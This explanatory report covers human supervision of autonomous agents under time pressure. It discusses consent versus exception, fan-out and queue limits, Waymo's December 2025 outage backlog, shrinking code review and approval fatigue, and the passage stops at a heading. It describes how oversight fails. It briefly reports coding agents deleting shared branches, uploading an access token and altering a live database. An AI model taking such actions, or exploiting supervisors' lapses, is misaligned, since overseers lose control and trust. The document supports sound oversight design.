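# Human oversight of autonomous systems under time pressure: deciding quickly and knowing when to intervene

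## What a supervisor of autonomous systems does

An agent is an autonomous system that chooses and carries out actions, such as software that writes and runs code or a vehicle that steers itself. A supervisor is a person who oversees one or more agents and can approve, refuse, stop or correct their actions. The supervisor often has only seconds or minutes to decide, and sometimes the right decision is to stop an agent that is following its rules. Pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant operators worked under these conditions long before software developers did, so much of the research is about cockpits and control rooms.

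In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its two core processes are monitoring, which means observing the system's behaviour and output for signs of trouble, and intervening, which means acting on those signs, for instance by correcting an output or halting a process. By this definition, oversight is effective if harm becomes rarer or less severe, so giving someone an approval button is not enough. Passi and Singh (2026) concluded in *The Oversight Fallacy*, after fieldwork on coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, that a pause button is of no use to a person who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

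### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to develop the idea, partly through work on remotely operated undersea vehicles, which are reviewed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Under the strict definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer controls the process through its own sensors and motors. The computer can therefore respond to new information with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. The name comes from an analogy with the workplace, where a manager gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions,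 then summarise the results. How closely the manager has to be involved depends on how capable the staff are.

An override replaces a decision the system has already made. For example, a lift operator sees a passenger about to enter while the doors are closing and presses the "door open" button. The mechanism has not failed, but the operator has seen something that its schedule did not allow for.

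Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience. For a developer with a coding agent, planning is deciding what to build and what the agent must leave alone, and instructing is writing the task description. The developer then monitors the agent's commands, intervenes to refuse one that would delete a shared folder, and afterwards applies the lesson by adding a rule about shared folders. A supervisor makes small adjustments continually during monitoring but feeds lessons back into plans only at long intervals. Sheridan later adds diagnosis, in *Automation*, as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The separation is useful because a supervisor can see that something is wrong without knowing what.

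*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the crash of an Airbus A300 on approach to Nagoya in 1994. The copilot had accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot tried to climb while the crew tried to descend. The crew could feel that the aircraft was hard to control but could not work out why, and the design did not let them overpower the autopilot by pushing against it. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. Olson also observes that, with automation, pilots make fewer wrong control movements but more often fail to act when they should.

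Coding agents add a difficulty that the lift does not have, because they may reach a goal by a route that nobody expected. Passi and Singh distinguish between delegating an action and delegating discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. A person who gives a coding agent a goal delegates both. Checking the finished code will not always reveal the route, because running a command or reading a password may leave no trace in the code change that a reviewer sees (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions as well as its code.

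### Management by consent and management by exception

Designers can give the supervisor a say over an agent's actions in two main ways. Under management by consent, the agent proposes an action and waits for the supervisor to approve it. Under management by exception, the agent acts unless the supervisor stops it. These are adjacent levels on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Dekker and Woods (1999) reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, and at level 6, the supervisor has a limited time to veto it before the machine goes ahead. If the supervisor doesn't respond, the machine waits at level 5 but acts at level 6.

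Management by exception also has an older and looser sense. Dekker and Woods trace it to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 wanted managers to receive only condensed reports with the unusual cases marked. A supervisor in this sense may have no veto window. The agents work, and the supervisor interrupts when something looks wrong.

When a system acts only with consent, the supervisor must judge every proposal. In coding tools, these proposals are requests for permission to run a command, change a file or contact an outside service. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and surveyed 115 more. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and the environment in which the agent was running. Practitioners understood what they could see,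 such as outputs and file changes, fairly well, but they understood much less about what the agent was doing out of view.

A person can consent to an automated action without understanding what will follow. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, put 30 Boeing 757 pilots through eight simulated descents. In each descent, either air traffic control gave instructions with incompatible goals or the automation carried out an instruction inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the action proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. Having to approve actions gave them a chance to catch the errors, but the displays gave poor feedback and the pilots had trouble predicting what the system would do next.

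Under management by exception, the supervisor doesn't have to approve routine actions but must stay vigilant, because no one will ask them to step in when they are needed. Dekker and Woods argue that the supervisor has to judge two things: whether the process has departed from normal, and whether the agents in charge are coping with the departure. An aircraft with a dead radio is abnormal, but a controller needs to intervene only if the crews around it are not going to manage. Alarms can detect the dead radio fairly easily, but it is much harder to automate the judgment of how well other people or machines will handle it.

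Experiments have not settled which arrangement is better. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies in which one person controlled several unmanned aircraft. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four aircraft, consent produced better performance than exception, more trust, and better situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Cummings and Mitchell, however, found that exception could improve performance in scheduling tasks for several aircraft, and that performance under consent could drop sharply as workload grew. These results may mean that consent works as long as the person can keep up. Pilots seem to agree. The 206 who answered the survey in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred consent, mostly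 because it kept them in control, but leaned towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less.

Coding agents have been moving in the same direction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or modified a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that, from August 2026, the default for most individual and team subscribers would be an automated check that reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The user's work becomes watching and interrupting, although this is not pure management by exception, since a classifier now approves the actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

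According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it still more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted more often, although The Decoder describes that increase as slight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of what it is capable of.

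### Deadlines and queues

A supervisor can run short of time for two reasons. One is a deadline on a single request. During the war in Iraq, the Patriot, a US Army missile system, fired at targets its computer had selected unless the crew vetoed the engagement within roughly 15 seconds. Crews did not veto the engagements that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues treat the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the crews lacked training, so the short deadline was not the only cause.

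The other reason is a queue, in which each request might be able to wait but every minute spent on one delays the rest by a minute. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. One developer, running five or six agents, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. Others failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for them.

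Queues and deadlines need different remedies. Reducing requests or adding supervisors shortens a queue, but a second supervisor does not lengthen a 15-second window. Preparation, a display that can be read at a glance, and a safe default action that the system takes if no answer comes all help with a deadline.

A supervisor can also face a deadline and a queue at the same time. Suppose three agents each announce an action at the same moment and allow 60 seconds for a veto, and a careful review takes 40 seconds. The supervisor finishes the first review in time, but the other two actions go ahead when the minute is up, one half reviewed and the other not reviewed at all. If the agents instead needed the supervisor's consent before acting, all three actions would be reviewed, but this would take two minutes and the agents would be idle while they waited.

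### The four outcomes of a verdict

No matter how the request arrives, the supervisor either stops the action or lets it pass, and the action is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Harm avoided | Harm occurs |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm: delay, and perhaps a second attempt | Work continues |

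The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. It doesn't measure false alarms, so a supervisor who refuses every action has a perfect catch rate even though the agents get no work done.

Intervening needlessly and failing to intervene seldom do equal harm. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a wrongly blocked action leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. The harmful or overeager actions in the company's log include deleting branches of a shared code repository, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to alter a live database. Similarly, a driverless train that fails to detect a person on the track can kill them, while a false alarm might lead only to unnecessary braking and a delay, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection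 in automatic train operation* (2025).

Stopping an autonomous system by mistake is not always less harmful than mistakenly letting it continue. The same train study cites earlier research in which false alarms damaged people's trust in a detection system, and their performance with it, more than misses did, though it expresses doubt that the finding applies everywhere. In air traffic control, holding back a whole stream of aircraft as a precaution reduces airspace capacity and adds to the controller's workload. A missile crew that vetoes a correct engagement leaves its own side undefended. The harm from either mistake depends on what the action would have done, whether anyone can undo it, and what happens in the meantime if it does not go ahead.

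Supervisors spend time even when their verdicts are correct. In most settings, by far the most common outcome is that they check a harmless action and let it pass.

### A supervisor of ten coding agents

An invented example makes these quantities easier to follow. One person supervises ten coding agents under management by consent. Each agent sends six requests an hour, a careful look at a request takes 40 seconds, and one request in 200 is harmful. The daily load is then:

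- 10 agents × 6 requests = 60 requests an hour
- 60 requests × 8 hours = 480 requests a day
- 480 requests ÷ 200 = 2.4 harmful requests a day

Ten agents is more than most developers run today, but it is feasible. Among the people Long and colleagues interviewed, the most common number was three at a time, and each person's maximum ranged from three to eight, except for one who could hand small jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The number of requests is at the high end of the range Anthropic describes, dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day. The rate of one in 200 is an assumption.

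On average, the supervisor sees 199 harmless requests for every harmful one, and a harmful one arrives about every three hours and twenty minutes. If harmful requests occur independently of one another, about one working day in eleven will have none, and the supervisor cannot know in advance which days those will be.

On the same figures, approving every action unread lets through 2.4 harmful actions a day, while refusing every action blocks 477.6 harmless ones. The two policies do equal damage if allowing a harmful action is about 199 times as damaging as blocking a harmless one. Losing a production database is far more damaging than that, and overwriting a scratch file is far less. Review is worth the supervisor's time only if it results in less total damage than either policy.

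A supervisor first finds out how many requests one person can handle. That depends on utilisation, the share of working time that requests take up, and it limits fan-out, the number of agents one person can look after before their performance falls below a set level. People also check requests less carefully when most of those they approve turn out to be harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue, so somebody must choose which requests reach a person. The supervisor then has to judge each of those quickly, override the agent where its rule does not fit the case, and sometimes step in without being asked while an agent is running. Past decisions can later become rules and training material. The last task is to test whether the supervision works by measuring how many harmful actions the supervisor stops.

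## How many requests one supervisor can handle

The ten coding agents in the running example send 60 requests an hour, which keep their supervisor busy for 40 minutes, a utilisation of 67 percent. In practice, the supervisor can take on fewer than the five extra agents that would fill the other 20 minutes, because requests arrive unevenly and people do not work at a constant speed.

### Fan-out

Researchers working on ground robots developed the usual way of calculating this limit in the early 2000s. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied it to unmanned aircraft. It needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work alone before its performance drops below a set level, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. While one agent works alone, the person has time to deal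 with NT/IT others, so the fan-out is:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

In the running example, each agent sends a request every 600 seconds. The supervisor spends 40 seconds on each request and the agent works alone for the other 560, so the fan-out is 560/40 + 1 = 15.

The fan-out depends only on the ratio of the time agents can work alone to the time the supervisor spends on each request, so doubling the first or halving the second would raise it to 29. Halving the time per request is riskier, because the supervisor would probably check less.

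Nobody could reach a fan-out of 15 in practice, because the supervisor would have to be busy every second of the hour, with each request arriving exactly as the previous one was finished. The formula also assumes that the agents are alike and independent. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, at various levels of autonomy.

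### Time that agents spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell objected that the formula leaves out waiting. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two vehicles need help together, one of them has to wait. A vehicle also waits if the person has not noticed that it needs help. Adding this waiting time (WT) to the denominator lowers the fan-out:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If an agent in the running example waits 40 seconds before the supervisor turns to it, the fan-out falls from 15 to 560/80 + 1 = 8.

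Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of them were officers or officer cadets. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13.

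Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and another showed it as a timeline. An "active" version of the timeline also marked periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. The most automated display used management by exception, in which the system armed and fired weapons unless the participant vetoed each action within 30 seconds.

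On average, drones waited 35 seconds when they were in a queue, but 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. Typically, the participant had forgotten to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a danger area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

Once Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, their estimates of how many drones one person could supervise fell by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the display. The 36 percent drop was for management by exception, which should have produced few queues. Participants had less to do under this arrangement but still failed to notice some of the drones that needed attention.

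The active display backfired. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods the computer predicted and neglected drones that already needed attention. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these participants were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had. Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain. The large share of unnoticed problems is a firmer result because it did not differ significantly between displays.

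They could not measure the additional time a person needs to rebuild a mental picture of a vehicle after working on a different one. Someone supervising coding agents similarly has to remember what an agent was supposed to do before judging what it proposes, and the 40 seconds in the running example have to cover that too.

The revised fan-out is better understood as a rough guide to how many agents one person can supervise without keeping them waiting long. It isn't a limit on how many requests that person can handle, because the formula counts an agent's wait in the queue as part of the time per request, even though the supervisor is working with another agent during that wait.

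### How a queue grows

Agents have to wait even if the supervisor notices every request at once. In the simplest queue that mathematicians study, requests arrive at random, one person answers them in order, and the time per request varies randomly around an average, here 40 seconds. A new request then finds utilisation/(1 − utilisation) requests ahead of it on average, including the one the supervisor is working on. Each of those takes 40 seconds, so:

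mean wait = utilisation/(1 − utilisation) × 40 seconds

With ten agents, utilisation is two thirds, so a new request has on average two others ahead of it and waits 80 seconds. The table shows how this changes as the supervisor takes on more agents. The last column is for agents that stop working after each request and send no more until it is answered.

| Agents | Utilisation if agents keep sending | Mean wait if agents keep sending | Mean wait if agents stop until answered |
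|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 80 s | 42 s |
| 12 | 80% | 160 s | 62 s |
| 14 | 93% | 560 s | 88 s |
| 15 | 100% | grows without limit | 104 s |
| 20 | more work than time | grows without limit | 225 s |

Going from 12 agents to 14 increases requests by a sixth but makes the wait three and a half times as long. A queue shrinks only when the supervisor has spare time, which falls from 12 minutes an hour to four. Variation in review times also lengthens the wait, because one difficult request delays all those behind it. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the waits in the third column would be half as long.

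When agents stop working while they wait for an answer, the queue can't grow endlessly, because each agent has at most one open request, but the agents do less work. The supervisor can answer at most 90 requests an hour, and each answer keeps an agent working for 560 seconds, so on average no more than 14 agents can be working at once, however many there are. Going from 15 agents to 20 adds less than two agents' worth of work. The supervisor may not see a backlog and may notice only that the agents seem slow.

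Including these waits lowers the fan-out to about eight, roughly half the original 15, even for a supervisor who never overlooks a request. Eight agents that stop until answered wait 28 seconds per request, and at that wait the formula allows nine agents. With nine agents, the wait rises to 35 seconds, and the formula allows only eight. A supervisor with eight agents is busy only about half the time.

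### The 70 percent limit

Cummings and Mitchell report that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. They cite three works for this limit: Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, Rouse's 1983 book on models of human-machine interaction, and a 2007 paper by Cummings and Guerlain on how many autonomous vehicles an operator can manage. None of these is about reviewing software agents' actions, so 70 percent is a reasonable starting point for a supervisor of coding agents but not an established limit.

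In the queue formula, the mean wait rises more and more steeply as utilisation increases, with no sudden change at 70 percent. It is 60 seconds at 60 percent utilisation, 93 seconds at 70 percent, 160 seconds at 80 percent and 360 seconds at 90 percent.

People also become less attentive as they get busier. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found in an experiment with 74 participants that higher utilisation went with longer waits caused by inefficient attention. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation of the task made the simulation reproduce the results more accurately. Real waits are therefore likely to rise faster than the queue formula predicts.

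At 70 percent utilisation, the supervisor in the running example could handle 63 requests an hour, or just over ten agents' worth, if handling requests were their only task. Cummings and Mitchell's measure of utilisation includes all of a person's tasks, however. A supervisor who spends 15 minutes of each hour planning work and writing instructions has 27 minutes left for requests before reaching 70 percent, which is enough for 40 requests, or six agents.

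### Why resting can raise output

The queue formula assumes that a request takes 40 seconds on average no matter how long the supervisor has been working. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, dropped this assumption. In their model, the time a person needs for a task depends on how busy that person has been. A variable x, between 0 and 1, keeps track of this:

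dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

b is 1 while the person is working and 0 while resting, and τ determines how much the past matters. x climbs towards 1 during work and falls back towards 0 during rest.

Savla and Frazzoli then make the time per task a function of x. In an earlier experiment, they found that this function was U-shaped, so people were slow after being very idle or very busy. That fits the Yerkes-Dodson law, a long-standing idea in psychology that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then gets worse.

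They proved that the best policy is to give the person a new task only when x is below a certain threshold, because no other policy can handle a higher rate of arrivals without the queue growing forever. Other tasks wait, and the system drops none of them. If people slow down enough when they are very busy, the maximum rate under this policy is higher than someone working nonstop could manage.

A supervisor who rests for part of each hour can answer more requests than one who works nonstop. As an invented example, suppose a review takes 40 seconds when the supervisor has been busy for at most 70 percent of the recent past, and the time rises steadily above that level, to 80 seconds for someone who never stops. The supervisor would answer 45 requests an hour working nonstop, but 63 working 70 percent of the time, because halving the time per request more than makes up for the 18 minutes of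 rest.

With these figures, holding requests back so the supervisor can rest raises output only if nonstop work would slow each review to more than about 57 seconds. If nonstop work slowed reviews only to 50 seconds, the supervisor could answer 72 requests an hour without a break, and resting would lower output.

In the model, a single burst of requests can also cause lasting trouble. At 60 requests an hour, the supervisor who slows to 80 seconds per request can keep up while rested. If a backlog builds up, the natural reaction is to work nonstop until it is gone, but the supervisor then answers only 45 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 15 an hour. If the supervisor instead rested enough to keep answering 63 an hour, the backlog would shrink, but only by three an hour.

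Later work refined the idea. Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, showed that maximum throughput is higher when tasks vary randomly in size than when they are all the same size, and presented preliminary evidence that the approach suits human operators. Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018), in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, found that the best schedule for a fixed number of similar tasks in a fixed period is to work without a break until utilisation reaches the highest level allowed, then alternate between rest and work. They chose that level in advance, so their result helps with scheduling breaks but isn't evidence for any particular limit.

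Holding requests back has drawbacks that these models leave out. Agents may stand idle, and a 15-second veto window is too short for the supervisor to recover before deciding. Savla and Frazzoli's model also measures people's speed but not the quality of their work. Under pressure, a supervisor may speed up by checking less, and the queue would then stay short even as the catch rate fell.

### Too little work

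If performance follows a U shape, a supervisor can also have too little to do. In 2009, the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight overshot their destination by 150 miles. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) attributes this to a loss of vigilance and situation awareness. Hart studied the problem with a long simulated mission in which people supervised a network of unmanned vehicles that needed little from them.

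Participants spent most of the time distracted, and they paid less attention as the hours went by. They also kept themselves much busier than the task required, and their utilisation tended towards the same level even though the amount of required work differed.

They did better in some respects and worse in others than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload. People who paid more attention performed better. Those who kept busier were better at finding and destroying targets, but their activity interfered with the automation's tracking of the targets. The evidence for a minimum level of utilisation is therefore weaker than for a maximum. A supervisor with few requests may still perform well, but only by staying attentive through long periods when nothing happens.

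### Requests that arrive together

All of these calculations treat requests as independent. Coding agents often share a server or a code repository, so a single fault can make all of them ask for help at once.

Suppose the ten agents in the running example all send a request in the same second. The last request waits six minutes before the supervisor gets to it, although utilisation over the day hardly changes. If these requests come on top of the usual 60 an hour, the supervisor needs 20 minutes to clear them. With 14 agents, the supervisor has so little spare time that clearing 14 extra requests takes two hours and 20 minutes.

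Companies that run driverless vehicles face the same problem on a larger scale. They employ remote assistants, who respond to requests from a vehicle but generally do not drive it. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how their assistants work. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, replied that its assistants only offer information or advice and that the truck remains in control (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

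Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for its fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants work from a shared pool, so none of them looks after a particular group of cars. Waymo explained in its reply to Markey that an assistant typically deals with a question within seconds and then returns to the pool. The cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before anyone answers.

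If the assistants were busy 70 percent of the time and the whole fleet was on the road, each car would get just under a minute of an assistant's time per hour. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether this is enough, because it depends on how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

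Sharing requests among a pool of people greatly reduces waiting when the requests are independent. In a pool of 70 people who are each busy 70 percent of the time, fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait, because all 70 people would rarely be busy at once. If one person worked alone and was equally busy, 70 requests in 100 would have to wait. Waymo's pool is less flexible because assistants may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle.

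Pooling gives little protection against an event that affects hundreds of cars at once. If requests tripled, the 70 assistants would face more than twice the work they could do, and over half of the new requests would join a backlog until the surge ended.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks an assistant for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports a concentrated spike in these requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the backlog of requests delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

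By Waymo's account, a surge of confirmation requests helped cause the blockages, but the city-wide gridlock resulted mainly from the scale of the power cut and the number of failed traffic lights.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

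The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, delaying people trying to get the cars moved. In at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and blamed an "operational management failure". Waymo's explanation is consistent with this. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But a city-wide power cut produces more requests when more cars are on the road, so the same precaution can overwhelm the assistants as the fleet grows.

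Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrive may therefore be a mistake, because some answers can free several vehicles and others none. The same is true of coding agents if several are waiting for one to finish.

A company could hire enough assistants for the worst hour of the year, but most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the time. Waymo instead decided to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. On the day of the power cut, it had paused the service and told cars to pull over. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. According to its reply to Markey, when they are very busy it brings in more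 assistants, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available.

If no assistant responds, an Aurora truck defaults to a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This makes a slow answer much less dangerous, but the truck has to be able to find a safe place to stop without help, which may be impossible in gridlock.

A larger emergency could test several of these measures at once. After the failures in the power cut, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

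### When demand stays above capacity

The power cut overloaded Waymo's assistants for hours, but code reviewers at software companies can be overloaded for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

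By April 2026, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests each as in early 2025. The company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median length of a pull request had also increased from 35 lines to 61.

The simple queue formula would predict ever longer waits. There were some delays: pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to completion than comparable ones. Mostly, however, people reviewed less:

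| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work therefore went into silent approvals. The company measured success by the number of completed pull requests, which did not show this change.

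He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, as the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, but reversals do not capture every defect, and a problem that makes code harder to maintain may take years to appear. Approving a change without comment does not prove carelessness, since the reviewer may have read it and found nothing wrong.

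Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests in AI research and development projects on GitHub. Among developers classed as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to under 30 percent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code showed signs of AI assistance.

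*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which used a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates reviewers' difficulties with the volume of changes. The interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they already have a high volume of changes, which would make any relief hard to see in a simple comparison of teams with and without it.

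He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as coding capacity. A company would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and would decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

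## How attention declines as approvals repeat

A supervisor can have enough time to examine every request and still stop doing so. Measuring utilisation won't detect this, because a person who approves at a glance appears to have spare capacity. Psychologists have studied several effects that contribute to approval fatigue, and some obvious remedies have failed in their experiments.

### Habituation to a familiar prompt

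Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), it happens because the brain forms a model of a warning when it first appears and compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning looks similar, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning itself, without deciding to.

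Vance and colleagues tested this with 102 students who installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. Each weekday, the students picked three apps from a list of ten, in an app store the researchers had secretly built. A warning listed the permissions each app wanted. Four permissions were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on these four and knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

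At first, students rejected 87 percent of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those whose warnings always had the same design rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76 percent. In a statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a correct rejection by about 2.7 percent if the design stayed the same and 1.2 percent if it changed.

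Neither overload nor a rarity of forbidden permissions can explain this decline. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which is as many prompts as the supervisor in the running example sees in five minutes. About a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. A day without warnings restored some of the students' attention, but not enough to stop the decline over the three weeks.

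Habituated people can also miss a change in the text of a prompt. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14 percent noticed immediately. A coding agent's permission prompts are similar because the box and buttons stay the same and only the command changes.

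### Watching for something that seldom happens

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task called the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews and similar teams. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the total decline came in the first 15 minutes.

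Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). However, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe recent experiments in which people's performance declined less when they were more motivated and interested. A supervisor who has a reason to care about the outcome may therefore stay alert longer than one who has only been told to concentrate.

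People also detect fewer signals when harmless events arrive faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. Adding agents that are just as safe as the existing ones could therefore lower the share of problems a supervisor catches.

Researchers disagree about what actually changes in the person. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell signals from non-signals from the willingness to report one. Sensitivity, written d′, measures the ability:

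d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the supervisor stops. The criterion is how much evidence the supervisor needs before stopping an action. Supervisors may also catch fewer harmful actions because they stop looking some of the time.

Suppose a supervisor's catch rate falls from 80 to 60 percent during the day. The false-alarm rate would give a clue to the cause:

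| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 80% | 5% |
| Later, if the supervisor wants stronger evidence before refusing | 60% | 1.3% |
| Later, if the supervisor is worse at telling harmful from harmless | 60% | 5% |
| Later, if the supervisor approves a quarter of requests unread | 60% | 3.75% |

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the vigilance decrement to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell, but Klein and Feltmate explain that later researchers have questioned this. False alarms are so rare in many of the experiments that sensitivity is hard to estimate, and some participants may have stopped watching. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline. The cause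 matters because a break should help someone who has stopped looking but may do little for someone who has become too reluctant to refuse.

Most of these experiments used brief signals, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Donald Broadbent concluded from the early research that detection does not decline when the signal remains visible. The vigilance decrement is therefore a greater concern under management by exception, where the supervisor watches a moving log, than under management by consent.

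### Missing harmful requests because they are rare

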